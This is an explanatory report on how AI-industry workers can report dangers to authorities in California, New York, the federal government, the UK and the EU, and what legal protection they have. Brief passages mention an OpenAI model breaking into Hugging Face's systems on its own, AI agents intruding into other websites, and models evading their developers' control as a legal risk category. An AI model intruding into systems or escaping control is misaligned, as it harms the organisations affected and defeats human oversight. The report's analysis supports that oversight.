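The tester's best hope is to show that the company broke its own published promises. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If the framework said that the company wouldn't release a model with these test results, the release would be a breach, and the attorney general could act. A worker who wants a response from California should therefore cite any passage in the framework or the company's public statements that the company has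 contradicted. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is hard to breach.

The two offices also need to share information, because a worker's tip may make sense only alongside a company's incident report, or may reveal what that report omits. SB 53 allows either office to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The Institute for Law & AI urges the two offices to collaborate closely and says that both need access to specialised expertise.

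### New York's portal and its new unit

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, appealed directly to AI workers on 17 September 2026 (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). She asked for information about "dangerous and potentially illegal activity" in the development of AI (quoted in Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026).

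Workers can report anonymously through a secure portal on the website of James's office. The appeal is open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and names no company or investigation, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A legal briefing on Mondaq warns companies to expect reports from current and former employees and contractors. Press accounts mention no deadline by which her office must reply.

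Her appeal covers danger, but her powers still mostly depend on illegality. Her office points to three statutes in particular:

- The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly.
- The SHIELD Act, already in force, requires reasonable security for personal data.
- The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids hacking, and James's office says that it can bring civil cases under it.

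Under the hacking statute, a worker who knew about an intrusion like the OpenAI model's into Hugging Face could report it as a possible crime, without having to argue about future risk. But the statute largely concerns people who gain access intentionally, and it isn't obvious whose intention counts when a model breaks in on its own. Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued or are considering suing over AI agents' intrusions into other organisations' websites, and that attorneys general have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws.

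On 17 November, James announced a unit to handle these cases, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It belongs to her office's Economic Justice Division and will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also give technical advice to investigators elsewhere in the office. Legal 500 says it is apparently the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI, but James was still recruiting its lawyers in late November. Any reports sent through the portal in September arrived before the office had this unit.

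### Who will oversee developers under the RAISE Act?

In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have the power to make rules for developers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The attorney general, who invites reports from workers, will take companies to court if they don't comply.

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, to oversee the state's technology laws. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) inferred that it would sit within the same department as the RAISE Act office, but the announcement gave no details of its structure or authority. DIGIT may be the RAISE Act office under another name, or a broader body beside it. Either way, a worker with a report should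 use the attorney general's portal for now.

The RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same minimum harm for a catastrophic risk. The main difference for reporting is that developers must disclose an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A worker who suspects a cover-up could therefore report a missed deadline almost two weeks earlier in New York.

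The power to make rules could matter more in the long run. California's attorney general has to work with the duties that legislators wrote in 2025. If New York's new office can require companies to do more about a particular danger, it could make some dangerous conduct a breach, and the ASSET Unit could then act on a worker's report of it. How far the act lets the office go won't be clear until it issues its first rules.

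Workers elsewhere can write to their own state's attorney general. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois has a frontier AI law similar to those of California and New York. Many attorneys general are elected, and Mondaq's survey of state enforcement argues that this encourages them to act early on AI risks that worry voters. Elections may also make them less interested in technical warnings that are hard to explain to voters.

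### Federal bodies in the United States

SB 53 also lists "a federal authority" among the recipients of a covered employee's report, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A federal body that receives such a report has to handle it under a mandate that covers something else.

The SEC accepts tips, including anonymous ones, from anyone about possible breaches of securities law. It can subpoena documents and witnesses. Its job is to protect investors, so the tester in the bioweapon example would need evidence that the company had misled them, for instance by saying that the model had passed its safety tests. The ban on defrauding investors also applies to private companies that sell shares. AIWI advises American workers that they may qualify for the SEC's protection if their information shows that a company materially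 misled its shareholders. The SEC investigates confidentially, so a person who sends a tip may get an acknowledgement and then hear nothing for years.

Workers have already used this route against an AI developer. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements could stop people from reporting to regulators, which the SEC has a rule against. They did not ask the SEC to judge a model. *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, from Whistleblower Network News, lists the complaint among several such episodes.

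The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Anyone can send it a report, anonymously if they wish, and it can demand documents and testimony from companies. The ban on deception would cover a developer that advertised safety tests it never ran. The ban on unfairness could in principle reach further, because it can cover practices likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A model that helps someone make a bioweapon might meet that test, but most of the victims would never have used the product, and the FTC's cases are usually about customers. The FTC does not resolve individual complaints, and the reporter probably won't learn the outcome.

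Members of Congress can accept reports from anyone on any subject, including lawful conduct. A committee can subpoena a company's records, call its executives to testify and publish what it finds, but it can't fine the company or stop a release. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from AI insiders in September 2024, and former employees of developers have used such hearings to describe risks that no regulator covers.

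How much a report to Congress achieves depends on who receives it, because committee chairs and majorities usually control subpoenas. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, so new chairs will take over in January. Each member's office decides for itself how to protect a source and whether to reply.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most relevant expertise but the least power. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce, and tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The department established it in 2025 to replace the US AI Safety Institute and serve as the industry's main point of contact in government. Its staff would understand a biology evaluation, but as established it could not demand documents,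 fine a company or block a release. It also doesn't seem to have a dedicated channel for workers. Like other outside testers, it relies on developers for access to their models, which gives it a reason to handle a tip cautiously.

### The United Kingdom

British law lets workers make protected disclosures to outside bodies on a list of "prescribed persons", each for matters within its remit. The list includes the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, but no entry appears to cover AI safety specifically.

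Some entries cover parts of the subject. The Information Commissioner takes reports about personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority takes reports about competition and consumer law. The Health and Safety Executive's remit includes risks to the public from people's work, and a lawyer might argue that this extends to releasing a dangerous model. But the executive mostly inspects places such as factories and building sites, so it would be a surprising choice to assess a language model. Members of the House of Commons are also on the list, but only for matters that already fall to another prescribed person.

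The UK has a public body with the right skills, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the government's technology department and tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Like CAISI, it is not a regulator and depends on developers for access. A disclosure about a danger to health or safety can already qualify for protection under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, even if nobody has broken a law, but British AI workers have no obvious authority to tell.

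A tester at Google DeepMind in London could use the EU's channel instead, if the model is available in the EU. The AI Office could then investigate the model, but the tester's protection from dismissal would depend on British law.

### Reports received so far

None of these bodies appears to have published a count of reports about AI developers. The Commission's page on its tool contains no figures, and New York's appeal is only a few months old. The first numbers may come from California. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised annual totals of covered employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services to do the same for critical safety incidents. Until then, nobody outside these offices can tell whether AI workers are using the channels, let alone whether a report has changed what a developer did.

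| Recipient body | Who may report | About what | Anonymity | What it can compel | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | People with a professional connection to a provider, in any country | AI Act breaches; other dangers to rights, health or public trust | Anonymous two-way inbox | Documents, model access, changes or withdrawal; fines | Receipt in 7 working days, remit in 14, feedback in 3 to 6 months |
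| California attorney general | Any employee on breaches; covered employees on catastrophic risk | Breaches of law, including SB 53; catastrophic risk | Hotline keeps identity confidential during initial review | Documents and testimony; penalties through the courts if a law is broken | No deadline in SB 53 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers; members of the public | Critical safety incidents | No dedicated route for workers | Incident reports from developers; no clear power to change conduct | No deadline in SB 53 |
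| New York attorney general | Workers with inside knowledge | Dangerous or potentially illegal AI development | Anonymous portal | Documents and testimony; lawsuits if a law is broken | No deadline announced |
| SEC | Anyone | Breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors | Accepts anonymous tips | Documents and testimony; penalties | Often only an acknowledgement |
| FTC | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Name optional | Documents and testimony; orders to stop a practice | Usually no outcome |
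| Congress | Anyone | Any subject | Depends on the member's office | Committees can subpoena records and witnesses; no fines or recalls | At the member's discretion |
| CAISI | No known channel for workers | Tests models with developers' consent | No known rule | Nothing, as established in 2025 | No known commitment |
| UK prescribed persons | Workers | Matters within each body's remit; apparently none for AI safety as such | Varies by body | Varies by body | Varies by body |

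## What protection does an AI worker have under laws already passed?

An authority can accept a report from anyone, but its willingness to listen does not stop the reporter's employer from firing them. Protection comes from separate laws, mostly employment laws, and it depends on four questions:

- Who is reporting? Some laws protect only employees, or only staff with certain duties, while others also protect contractors.
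- What are they reporting? Many laws cover only lawbreaking, while a few also cover dangers.
- Whom do they tell? A law may protect an email to an agency but not the same email to a newspaper.
- What grounds do they have? Reasonable belief is usually enough.

A worker needs a good answer to all four questions. For example, someone whose job falls outside the law's definition isn't protected, even with strong evidence of a grave danger.

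### Any employee, but only lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report suspected violations of the law. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, they may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They may also testify to a public body holding an inquiry. They need reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule. The protection applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, so it includes safety staff who are employed to find problems.

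The section also covers people who haven't reported anything. An employer may not punish an employee because it believes they might report, because they refused to take part in something illegal, or because a relative of theirs blew the whistle.

Devin Kim's case against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, shows how a worker might bring a safety concern under this statute. Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in a California court on 9 June 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he says he warned executives that releasing Grok without proper guardrails "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, promote discrimination and share instructions for weapons of mass destruction. He also says he was due to present his safety findings to his team in September 2025, but a co-founder fired him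 first. xAI had not commented when the article appeared, and Kim's claims remain allegations.

Kim can't rely on SB 53 because it took effect on 1 January 2026, after his dismissal. That may be why his warnings about unlawful acts and discrimination are so prominent, since Section 1102.5 requires him to point to a law. He also alleges that the co-founder misrepresented metrics to avoid an audit under European Union rules, but a breach of those rules alone probably wouldn't count, because the section lists only local, state and federal law.

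### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Failing to do so breaks the law, so Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. The Institute for Law & AI considers this expansion of what employees can report the act's major success. Employees can now report a company's misleading statements about its safety framework, but only to the authorities or inside the company.

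The act also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but here it is much narrower. The reporter must be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Besides the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

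- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The second category therefore excludes a cyberattack that a human directs, however much damage it does, and hundreds of deaths that a model causes one at a time. The California Legislature also excluded lawful activity of the federal government and information that is publicly available in similar form. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the federal exclusion, citing atomic tests in Nevada that were lawful but harmed people's health.

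The act doesn't make clear exactly who is a covered employee. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and one kind of incident is unauthorized access to model weights that leads to loss of property. A broad reading would therefore include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only those members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

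The law already lets workers report concerns before they result in such dramatic harm, as Luskin argues it should. The list of incidents determines whose job qualifies, while the report itself needs only a foreseeable and material risk. The reasonable cause standard isn't unusually strict either, since Section 1102.5 already used it. Luskin's objection to the size of the threshold is stronger, because a worker may be sure that a model is dangerous but have no sound way to estimate how many people it could hurt.

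A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Telling a friend on the safety team who has no such authority would not qualify. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that "a federal authority" includes members of Congress, so an employee who wants to brief a senator on a danger that breaks no law should see a lawyer first.

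*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The removal of contractors matters most to workers. A California Legislature analysis dates the Assembly's major rewrite to 5 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* records the bill's adoption eight days later.

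A change in which developers have transparency duties under SB 53 affects workers less directly. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee analysis described these developers by their computing power. By September, the Assembly's description also included annual revenue of more than $500 million. The ban on retaliation still applies to every frontier developer. But one with lower revenue has no duty to publish or follow a safety framework, so it can abandon its own safety policy without breaking SB 53, and an engineer who reports this may have no protection.

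### Which companies count now?

California does not appear to have published a list of frontier developers. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue test for a large frontier developer. The institute's list is out of date, but no verified list has replaced it.

Mondaq's more recent *Illinois SB 315* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies that a similar Illinois law could affect. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco that November, calls the same group the "Frontier AI Companies", except that it replaces xAI with SpaceX, which has bought xAI. That label comes from plaintiffs who want a court to restrain the companies, and no court or agency has found that all five meet SB 53's definition.

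Google and Meta passed $500 million in revenue long ago, and xAI must now count SpaceX's revenue because the test includes affiliates. It is less clear whether each company has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by further training a model it already has. All five have probably crossed it, but this is an inference from the scale at which they work.

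The act protects a worker who has reasonable cause to report a danger but turns out to be wrong about it. It does not clearly protect one who is wrong about whether their employer is a frontier developer. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the act's definitions by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover.

### Three workers and one danger

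Suppose a large frontier developer's tests show that an unreleased model gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent. An internal memo estimates how many people an attack could kill. Executives read the memo and approve the release.

Three people know about this and write to California's attorney general. The first is a safety researcher who ran the tests. The second is a product engineer who is building the app that will contain the model and came across the memo in a shared folder. The third is a contract tester, supplied by an outside firm, who helped probe the model. The company finds out and gets rid of all three.

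If the memo predicts 49 deaths and no other serious injuries, and no law is broken, neither statute protects any of them. The harm is too small for SB 53, and Section 1102.5 requires a violation of the law.

The researcher would have a good reply in practice. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and an attack that killed 49 people would almost certainly injure others. The act also concerns the risk of a large incident, not the average forecast. If the memo's best guess is 49 deaths, with a fair chance of 200, she can reasonably believe that the danger qualifies. The threshold's main harm may therefore be that worried employees who try to do this calculation alone decide not to report.

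If the predicted death toll is 51, SB 53 protects the researcher because assessing this risk is the researcher's job. It doesn't protect the engineer, who read the same memo and wrote to the same office, though she might argue that she is "addressing" the risk if her work includes the filters that block questions about weapons. The tester, a contractor, probably has no claim either, because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

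If the company's published framework promised not to release a model that gives this kind of help, the release breaches SB 53, and the number of deaths no longer matters. Section 1102.5 then protects both the researcher and the engineer.

Whether the tester has a claim against the developer depends on her contract. Section 1102.5 counts certain "client employers" as employers. These are, broadly, businesses that use a labour contractor's workers for their own usual work. If a staffing firm employs her and sends her to the developer, the developer may count as an employer. If she is self-employed, or works for an evaluation firm that sells the developer finished reports, she probably has no claim against the developer. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period could try to persuade a court that they are really an employee.

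| Danger reported to the attorney general | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Contracted tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 deaths, no other serious injuries, no law broken | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| 51 deaths, no law broken | SB 53 | None, unless her duties include this risk | Probably none |
| Breach of the published framework, any number of deaths | SB 53 and Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 if a staffing firm employs her; otherwise probably none |

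If they had written to a newspaper instead, neither statute would have protected any of them, even from the gravest and most imminent danger.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower statute, Section 740 of its Labor Law, would treat the three workers much more alike. It covers current and former employees and individuals working as independent contractors. It protects reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify as such a danger. All three workers could probably claim protection for reporting the 49-death forecast if they worked in New York.

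Under the New York statute, but not California's, the worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, and cases where the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the problem and won't fix it. The second exception fits the nerve agent example, because the executives had read the memo.

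These protections matter more because the RAISE Act bars private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A worker who suffers retaliation in New York would sue under the general statute.

The EU Directive covers more people than either state's law. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. That could matter to an AI researcher whose spouse works for the same company or one of its business partners. The Institute for Law & AI observes that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and that SB 53 does not protect family members. Section 1102.5 does protect relatives, but only those who work for the same employer as the whistleblower.

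The Directive offers weaker protection than New York's statute for reporting lawful dangers. It covers breaches of listed areas of EU law, including conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, but it doesn't cover a danger that no EU rule addresses. This may not matter in the nerve agent example, because the release could breach the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. All three workers could then qualify for protection if EU law governs their working relationship.

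| Law | Contractors | Relatives | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Section 1102.5 | Some workers from staffing firms | Only if they work for the employer concerned | No |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Catastrophic risks, for covered employees |
| New York, Section 740 | Yes, if they are individuals | No general protection | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
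| EU Directive | Yes | Yes, against retaliation at work | Only conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule |

Illinois has copied much of California's approach. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a covered employee in almost the same words as California's SB 53. Mondaq reports that workers will also be able to use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

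Illinois's SB 315 protects whistleblowers, but those protections may not be in force yet. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, its ban on retaliation and its anonymous internal channels take effect on 1 January 2028, while Mondaq gives 1 January 2027 for the law as a whole. Wilson Sonsini explains that only the attorney general can enforce the new AI act, so a dismissed worker could not sue under it.

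The worker may still be able to sue under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which allows private lawsuits and already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger. A product engineer in Illinois therefore doesn't have to wait for the new law, or prove that her job makes her a covered employee. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* reports that SB 315 also amends the Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation over good-faith reports.

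Connecticut has followed California's template. According to Wilson Sonsini, the state's ban on retaliation takes effect on 1 October 2026 and its requirement for anonymous channels on 1 January 2027.

### What a confidentiality agreement cannot forbid

Most AI workers have signed a confidentiality agreement. In California, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making the reports that SB 53 protects. It also may not enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting lawbreaking under Section 1102.5. For other employees, Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" against such reports but doesn't mention contracts. A court might well decide that a standard agreement every employee must sign counts as a policy, but these employees would have to argue that it does.

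An employee who hands over documents may lose the protection of Section 1102.5, which doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception. If the researcher and the engineer both sent the memo to the attorney general, the company could argue that it fired the engineer for taking a trade secret, not for reporting. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act may protect her from a trade secret lawsuit, but its immunity doesn't expressly stop her employer from firing her. She would be safer describing the memo and letting the attorney general demand it.

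Federal securities law also protects workers in every state. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC has fined companies under the rule for the wording of their agreements alone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to get the legal department's permission before discussing the investigations. The SEC knew of no case in which the clause had stopped anyone. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements let departing staff report to agencies but made them give up any reward for doing so.

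Both cases are relevant to the complaint that whistleblowers made to the SEC about OpenAI in July 2024. In their letter, which the Washington Post published, they alleged that the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements banned disparagement with no exception for reports to the SEC, and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

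The exit release that OpenAI used until May 2024 let staff give information to agencies, but the complaint also covered other agreements. If the KBR decision is a guide, OpenAI's statement that it never took back anyone's equity would not be a full defence, because an agreement's wording can break the rule even if it is never enforced. The SEC does not seem to have taken any public action over the agreements, so the allegations remain untested.

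Rule 21F-17 also protects only a worker's communication with SEC staff about possible securities violations. It would cover the researcher if her company had falsely told investors that the model passed its safety tests, but not if the company had told them the truth and released the model anyway.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Even a worker with a good answer to all four questions must show that the employer punished them for the report, and the employer will nearly always give another reason.

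California splits the burden of proof between the employee and the company. Under SB 53, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though it need not be the only reason or the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Claims under Section 1102.5 work the same way, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in 2022. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide to the state's employment law, explains that the court rejected an older federal test that would have left the employee to prove that the employer's explanation was a pretext.

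The case of Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, shows how hard this can still be. She had opposed a product launch that would have allowed erotic content in ChatGPT. According to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, the firing followed a leave of absence, and OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* credits the story to the Wall Street Journal, so the coverage is less independent than the number of articles suggests.

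The timing is consistent with retaliation, and equally with a company acting on a complaint that happened to arrive then. OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence that would help distinguish the two, such as the date of the colleague's complaint, whether the people who decided to fire her had also argued with her about the product, and how the company had treated similar accusations against people who had not objected to a launch. Both explanations could also be partly true, if the complaint was real but managers pursued it harder because she had become inconvenient. The contributing-factor test exists for such mixed motives, but she would still need evidence of what the managers were thinking.

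She might also have no claim under these statutes even if OpenAI did fire her for objecting. Erotic content for adults is generally legal, and it is far from the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. Her objection would probably be protected only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, for example by exposing children to the material. An employer in California can therefore punish someone for raising a safety concern without it counting as retaliation under these statutes.

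A worker has less to prove under the EU Directive than under Californian law. Once the worker shows that they made a qualifying report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its action. In California, the worker must also supply evidence that the report and the harm were connected before the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

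### What a worker can win

A worker who wins under Section 1102.5 can get their job and benefits back and recover lost wages, according to LaborLawCenter's *CA Whistleblowers Protection*, a workplace notice. The court can also order the employer to pay the worker's legal fees.

SB 53's own remedies are less certain. The act provides for legal fees and court orders, but Luskin points out that it doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the Labor Code's existing remedies apply. If Luskin is right to worry, the safety researcher who warned of a catastrophic risk that broke no law would have a weaker claim to compensation than the engineer who reported a broken promise. Luskin suggests that the researcher could also sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a claim California's courts have long allowed. It generally requires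 a policy based on a statute or the constitution, so the researcher would have to argue that SB 53 itself establishes one.

The fixed penalty for retaliation is small. Under Section 1102.5, an employer owes each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in about eleven minutes. The penalty also applies only to violations of "this section", so it may not cover retaliation that breaches only SB 53.

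By contrast, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for each breach of the act's transparency rules, including a failure to follow its own framework. Releasing the nerve agent model in breach of the framework could therefore cost the company a hundred times the penalty for firing the engineer who reported it. Both sums are small for a company of that size. A lawsuit from the engineer is a larger threat, because a senior AI worker who is fired can lose pay and equity worth millions of dollars.

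A temporary court order may be even more valuable, since a lawsuit can take years. Under SB 53, a covered employee can ask for one by showing reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and the order stays in force during an appeal. But the order can't stop the company from disciplining or dismissing the employee for unrelated conduct, so a company could get around it with an accusation like the one against Beiermeister.

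Many of these disputes may never reach a judge. SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, Luskin notes, and a state could not easily ban them because federal arbitration law overrides most state bans. An arbitrator's decision binds only the two sides and often stays confidential. If companies send their retaliation cases to arbitration, it could be a long time before any court decides who is a covered employee.

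## What protections have been proposed for AI workers?

The three workers in the nerve agent example reported the same danger, but California law gave them different rights. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a federal bill, would treat them much more alike. It sets no minimum number of deaths and no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it would protect the product engineer as fully as the safety researcher. Congress has not passed it, and some supporters think a few words in it could undo much of its value.

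### Who could report, and to whom

The Act covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not only AI developers. For example, a nurse who reports that her hospital is using a diagnostic model in breach of federal rules could qualify.

These workers could report two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be about as capable as the state of the art at the time.
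- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

A badly guarded server would be a security vulnerability if it held the weights of a company's newest model, even if nobody had stolen anything yet, but probably not if it held a three-year-old model. An employee who foresaw the OpenAI model's escape into Hugging Face's systems would have had to report it as a danger rather than a security vulnerability, because the risk was not that someone would acquire the model.

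Workers could report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could therefore tell a senator about a danger that breaks no law, a disclosure that SB 53 may not protect. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. In each case, a reasonable belief is enough, even if it is mistaken.

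Breaches of state law don't count as violations under the federal bill. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, describes this as a serious gap because states have written most of the new AI rules. An engineer who reports that her company is ignoring the safety framework it published under SB 53 has not reported a federal violation. In California she could rely on Section 1102.5, but a colleague in another state might have no comparable protection.

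### From the Labor Department to court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under a procedure that Congress wrote for airline whistleblowers. The burdens of proof match those in SB 53. If the department has made no final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial, unless she caused the delay in bad faith.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists a six-year deadline for workers' claims, but that limit applies only to the lawsuit. Workers must first file a complaint with the department, and the airline procedure allows just 90 days for that. A worker who relied on the six-year limit could miss the complaint deadline and lose her claim.

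A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal fees. The value of the doubled pay would depend heavily on whether it includes equity, which makes up much of an AI worker's income. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median total pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For such an engineer, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million with equity included and $480,000 to $620,000 without it.

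Gitau and colleagues think the Act probably lets workers recover lost equity, but courts have called such losses speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages. They propose explicitly including equity in the definition of back pay. This seems an easy improvement, since it costs nothing to an employer that doesn't retaliate.

They also want to protect workers on visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship. Withdrawing sponsorship because of a report would count as retaliation, and the worker could stay and work in the country for up to two years, or longer if the complaint was still pending. Without such a rule, a worker might have to leave the country long before she could win her case.

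Another proposal would presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. California's SB 497 already does this, so workers there who are punished within that period don't need separate evidence linking the punishment to their report.

The proposed penalties are more ambitious. The Act contains no fine, and Gitau and colleagues suggest one of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Under their proposal, managers who deliberately retaliate could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Most of the cases for which AI workers need a new law involve such a danger, so five years would be the usual maximum. Adding prison terms would make it harder to keep both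 parties' support for the bill.

### What the Act would do to exit agreements

The Act would prevent any contract or condition of employment from waiving a worker's rights, and any agreement from forcing her into arbitration before she seeks relief. SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration. Congress can impose such a ban more easily than a state can. The Act's wording closely follows a clause of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that LawAI recommended as a model.

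The Act would have given staff only partial protection from OpenAI's 2024 exit release. It would have voided departing staff's waiver of whistleblowing claims, but only for claims under the Act. It probably would not have stopped the company from threatening the equity of people who refused to sign, because the Act forbids punishing someone for making a report, and OpenAI gave the same terms to people who had reported nothing. The ban on disparaging the company in public would also have survived, because the Act doesn't protect public criticism.

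Gitau and colleagues would forbid employers to impose or keep any agreement that could reasonably discourage a protected report, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does in securities law. LawAI considered both this ban and simply making such agreements unenforceable, and thought the second would be less controversial. The OpenAI episode supports the ban because, by OpenAI's own account, it never took back anyone's equity, so there was no enforcement to prevent.

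### When is a danger reportable?

The Act can be compared with two sets of drafting advice. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) lists best practices for any statute that protects AI workers. Ganz and Koch also worked on the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, so much of the detailed commentary on the Act comes from the same few people. The second set, LawAI's guide, is independent of them and predates the final version of SB 53.

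| Question | The Act | Ganz and Koch | LawAI |
|---|---|---|---|
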